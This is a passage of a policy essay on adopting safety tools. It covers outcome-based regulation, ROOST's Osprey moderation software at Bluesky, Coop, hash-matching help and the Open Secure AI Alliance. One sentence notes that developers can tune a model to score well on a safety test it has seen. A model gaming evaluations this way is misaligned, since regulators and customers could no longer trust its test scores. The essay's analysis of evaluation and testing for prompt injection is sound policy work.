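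Supporters can reply that a rule should require a result and leave the choice of tool open. CISA told agencies which flaws to remove without telling them which scanner to buy, and companies like Bitsight could see from outside whether the agencies had removed them. Rules can also change when they work badly. Google switches off checks that annoy its developers, and CISA rewrote its directive in less than five years.

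This reply is more convincing for software flaws than for AI. It is possible to check whether a server has the fix, but nobody can inspect a chatbot and declare it safe. A regulator would have to rely on something measurable, such as a test score, and developers can tune a model to do well on a test they have seen. An outside body could keep its test questions secret, but somebody would have to pay for writing new ones.

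A milder rule would avoid most of these problems. It could require developers to test for a named risk, such as prompt injection, and publish the method and the error rates. Developers could use any tool, and customers could see if they had picked a weak one. Large companies could manage this easily, but a team of five might not have anyone who knows how to run the test.

### Help with installation

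ROOST's *Coop 1.0* makes a similar point about child safety, arguing that a legal mandate "doesn't write the code". ROOST's best-documented success is Osprey, software that lets a platform's moderators write rules and apply them automatically to posts and accounts. The chat platform Discord built Osprey and released it through ROOST. The social network Bluesky was only planning to adopt the tool when ROOST announced it in 2025, but Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* describes it in daily use there.

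Before Osprey, Bluesky's analysts needed an engineer to program every new rule. Osprey gave them a simpler language for writing rules and a screen for investigating suspicious accounts. To install it, Bluesky's engineers connected it to the network's stream of events, wrote functions for its moderation actions and had Osprey send its decisions to Bluesky's moderation console. The team now writes 22 rules a month, up from 13. One rule labels new accounts as spammers if they come from certain countries and link to a known T-shirt seller. Osprey handles over 45 million events a day at Bluesky and triggers more than 100,000 enforcement actions.

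This is full adoption, but it is less clear whether Bluesky's users are safer. Some of the 100,000 actions may be mistakes, and Chang gives no error rate and no count of harmful posts before and after the change. ROOST published the account and Bluesky is one of its partners, so neither is disinterested. It is also hard to tell how much ROOST's help mattered, because Bluesky's head of trust and safety credits the company's own engineers with the quick installation.

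The evidence for other users is weaker. ROOST also names Discord and Matrix, an open chat network, as users of Osprey. Discord made the tool, so its use doesn't show whether recommendations work. Matrix may be a second real adopter. In slides from early 2026, ROOST described it as using Osprey but gave no figures like Bluesky's.

The evidence that companies use Coop, ROOST's dashboard for moderators, consists mostly of names. The notes to Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, a podcast episode with ROOST's head of product, mention Bluesky. A copy of ROOST's project page for Coop lists Kyodo, Notion and Musubi as production users. These names may all be accurate, but they don't show how much of each company's moderation runs through Coop. ROOST's *Trust & Safety Across the Fediverse* (2026) describes developers of independent social networks as "thrilled" that they could connect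 to Coop and Osprey, which shows only that they were interested.

ROOST offers a cheaper kind of help with hash matching. In June 2025 it took over regular office hours where platforms can get started with Meta's free matching software, solve problems live and meet other users. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* reports that new platforms have since adopted the software. A catalogue could hold similar office hours for its most important tools. Newcomers could also learn there from people who already use a tool, the kind of contact that programmers in Murphy-Hill and Murphy's interviews found most persuasive.

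Individual help takes a lot of staff time. An engineer who spends two weeks with each team can help about 25 teams a year, so reaching 1,000 teams in a year would take 40 engineers. Help also doesn't guarantee results. In the smaller literacy trial, schools offered training did no better than schools offered nothing. A safety tool may be easier to pass on than a way of teaching, but a catalogue keeper should still check whether the teams it has helped are using the tool a year later.

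### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 NVIDIA and other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools for AI security (NVIDIA, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*). NVIDIA provided NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Other contributions include Microsoft's MDASH, which directs AI agents to look for exploitable bugs, and Hugging Face's Safetensors, a safe file format for storing models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In August the alliance added guidelines called SAFE and more tools for securing agents (Kerravala, *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, 2026).

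All of this concerns what members have supplied. Safetensors had many users long before the alliance existed, so its popularity isn't evidence that the alliance works. A company outside the alliance that installed NOOA after the launch and still ran it a year later would be better evidence, but nobody could have shown this by December 2026.

One advantage the alliance has over the OECD is that its members run services developers already use. If Hugging Face tested every popular model it hosts with a scanner like garak and displayed the results on each model's page, developers would see them while choosing a model, without having to look for a scanner.
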